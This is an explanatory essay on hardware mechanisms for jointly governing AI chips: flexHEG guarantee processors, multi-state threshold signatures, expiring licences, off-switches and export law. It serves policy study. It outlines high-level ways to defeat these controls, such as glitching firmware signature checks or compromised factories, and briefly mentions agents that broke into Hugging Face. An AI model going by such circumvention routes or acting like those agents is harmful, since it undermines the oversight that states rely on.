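Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how chips could enforce jointly signed rules. Their design, known as flexHEG, works as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure. If anyone tries to open it, the enclosure wipes the secret keys inside and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
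2. A *guarantee processor* in the same enclosure sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions that pass.
3. The guarantee processor keeps signed records of the chip's work. Processors on different chips can add up their records and certify, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about it.
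4. The processor compares the work with the rules in its firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, and blocks whatever breaks them.
5. It accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them. These could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states.
6. Each version of the firmware expires, perhaps after three months. The chip then stops unless it has received a new version or an extension.

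States could also use the processors only to check one another's claims, without enforcing limits. Either way, the processors can check a computation but can't determine its purpose. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, so the rules might have stopped an oversized training run but not the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The design partly addresses the problem of stolen copies. The processor can encrypt a model so that only approved chips can run it, but this protection lasts only until somebody extracts the model from one of those chips.

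### Five states and one set of rules

Suppose five states hold one share each, and all advanced AI chips follow whatever rules *k* of them have signed.

| Signatures needed | States that must collude to impose a harmful rule | States that can block an urgent rule | If one state leaves or loses its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 | Any three of the other four can still change the rules |
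| 4 of 5 | 4 | Any 2 | The other four must all agree |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 | Nobody can change the rules |

If approval from three of the five states is enough to change the rules, those three could turn the rules against the other two. As examples, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state, and pressure on the leading AI developer to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But if every state has a veto, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

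A threshold of three signatures also allows two contradictory rules to pass if one state signs both. The quorum formula for decisions that could conflict requires four signatures to tolerate one treacherous state out of five.

A stolen key share is more dangerous than a lost one, because a harmful rule then needs one fewer corrupt government to approve it. If enough of the other states cooperate, they can issue new shares without changing the public key in the chips. If all five shares are required, they cannot do this after one is lost, and every chip stops working when its firmware expires.

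To avoid such a shutdown, Aarne and Petrie would require all the states to approve new rules but only some fraction of them, such as a majority, to extend the old ones. A single state could then block new rules without shutting down the chips. The fraction must not be too small, because if one signature were enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Other states could ask for proof of which version its chips were running, but it might claim that the chips still using the old rules had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

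### Stopping chips by order or by expiry

The states could use their signatures to order chips to stop, or to issue licences that the chips need to run. Petrie and colleagues consider only the licences reliable, because a chip's owner can block a stop order.

If a chip's licence needs signatures from four of five states, any two of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign. If it needs three signatures, any three can. Aarne and Petrie also consider a licence that any one major state could issue. Chips would then stop only if all the states refused, which protects against political abuse but lets a single reckless state keep a dangerous system running.

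The states cannot revoke a licence before it expires, so licences are a slow way to shut down chips. If an emergency is equally likely at any time, a three-month licence will have an average of about 45 days left when it occurs, and a weekly licence will have three and a half. Shorter licences, however, give the states more chances to miss a renewal by accident. The next table assumes, for illustration, that each state independently fails to sign in time for 5 percent of renewals.

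| Signatures needed to renew | Chance that a renewal fails | Expected failures a year, three-month licences | Expected failures a year, weekly licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.9 | 12 |

Weekly licences with three signatures look best in this table, but three signatures are also the easiest to obtain corruptly. It would make sense to combine the licences with signed stop orders. The orders would stop cooperative owners' chips within minutes, and the licences would eventually stop the rest.

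Licences can also expire after a set amount of use instead of a set time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of computing operations, after which the user has to apply for more. A chip running constantly on a large training run would use up its budget sooner than one that was often idle. A central authority would issue the licences, and the paper identifies forged licences as a major risk. Threshold signatures would help, since a forger would have to steal key shares from several governments instead of a single key from one office.

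An owner might also try to remove the part of the chip that checks the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat blocks throughout it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and halts it when the licence runs out, which makes the whole chip unusable.

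### When the signatures do not matter

All five signatures are useless if the firmware that checks them is faulty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which someone replaces a device's firmware and disturbs the voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. This requires physical access to each device. A software flaw could be much worse, because one state might use it to remove the restrictions on huge numbers of chips at once while its rivals' chips stayed restricted.

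Aarne and Petrie estimate how that risk affects an agreement between two rivals. In their model, staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth *V*. The probability that a race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and the probability that the side that breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe is *p*. Losing the race is worth nothing, so breaking the agreement is worth *V*(1 − *d*)*p*, and both sides stay as long as this is less than 1. If *V* is 1.5 and *d* is 0.1, they stay unless *p* exceeds 0.74. If *V* is 2, the limit falls to 0.56.

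A secret way around the rules raises *p*, because the other side needs time to free its own chips. If the chips only verify claims, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, although it cannot physically stop anyone from cheating. They also assume that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. A government that thought losing was survivable would be more tempted to cheat.

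For states that still want enforcement, Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. The second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. However, the two teams would work from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes when they did that. Any accidental difference between the processors would also lock a chip that was doing nothing wrong.

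### Is a remote switch a gift to hackers?

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues that no such switch should exist. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) called built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can turn off. The Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged backdoors, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported.

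The objection is most convincing against a secret switch with a single holder. Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design that buyers can inspect, and under joint control an attacker would need shares from several governments to sign a false rule. But an attacker who only wants to cause a shutdown doesn't need any shares. If licences require signatures from four of five states, the attacker can disable two states' signing offices until the existing licences expire.

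States could sign licences a few weeks early to leave time for repairs, though this would also delay a justified stop. Permanent fallback rules could also let unlicensed chips do small jobs and run models already approved as safe, so that a hospital could keep using its model during a dispute between governments. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these rules or withdraw approval from a model that later proved dangerous.

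### Old chips and trusted factories

Most of the chips that could train a dangerous model in the next few years will lack these mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began in December 2026, the new chips would replace the older ones in frontier development between 2030 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts a long transition in which older chips run with few guarantees or none.

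Retrofitting would be faster. A data centre could replace the card that connects its chips to the network with one that also acts as a guarantee processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that developers could design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. But a separate part is easier for an attacker to disconnect, so it needs a strong enclosure or regular inspections.

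The people who make and inspect the chips may matter more than the governments that sign the rules. A factory that secretly left out the signature check would give its government chips that worked without approval from any of the five states. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc keep inspectors at the factories, send chips to randomly chosen testing centres, and closely examine about one in a thousand finished devices.

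At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance falls to about 10 percent for 100 devices and 0.1 percent for one. Sampling therefore gives reasonable protection against a secret data centre, which needs many chips, but very little against the theft of a model, for which one compromised chip may be enough. Signatures also would not prevent a state with its own factories from resuming production of ordinary chips.

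*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system to reduce the need for trusted chips. The system would use passive splitters on the optical cables to copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, and record digital fingerprints of the data for later checking. For a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens (pieces of text) a second, the paper estimates an output of about 40 gigabytes a second, which equipment already on sale can handle. The complete system is still a concept, and it could reveal a violation but not stop one.

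### What exists at the end of 2026

There appears to be no public prototype of an AI chip that needs several states' signatures to run. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unlikely. Simpler location checks are much closer to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and uses the reply time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The Center for AI Safety, which supports requiring such checks, reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

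In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

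Those requirements come from the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, and the department could choose periodic inspections instead of technology in the chip. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection.

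The bill is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

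Under the Chip Security Act, the US government alone would set the requirements, so the act would not create joint control. Nor would it create a switch for disabling chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned a bill that would also have kept chips from starting up without a proper export licence. That bill would have created a switch controlled by one government.

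Proposals for international agreements take joint control furthest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that produce the most advanced chips, which could require security features to be built into the chips. One option is a chip that begins a frontier training run only after every party signs its approval. Any party could then prevent a run from starting, but none could end it early unless the approval also expired.
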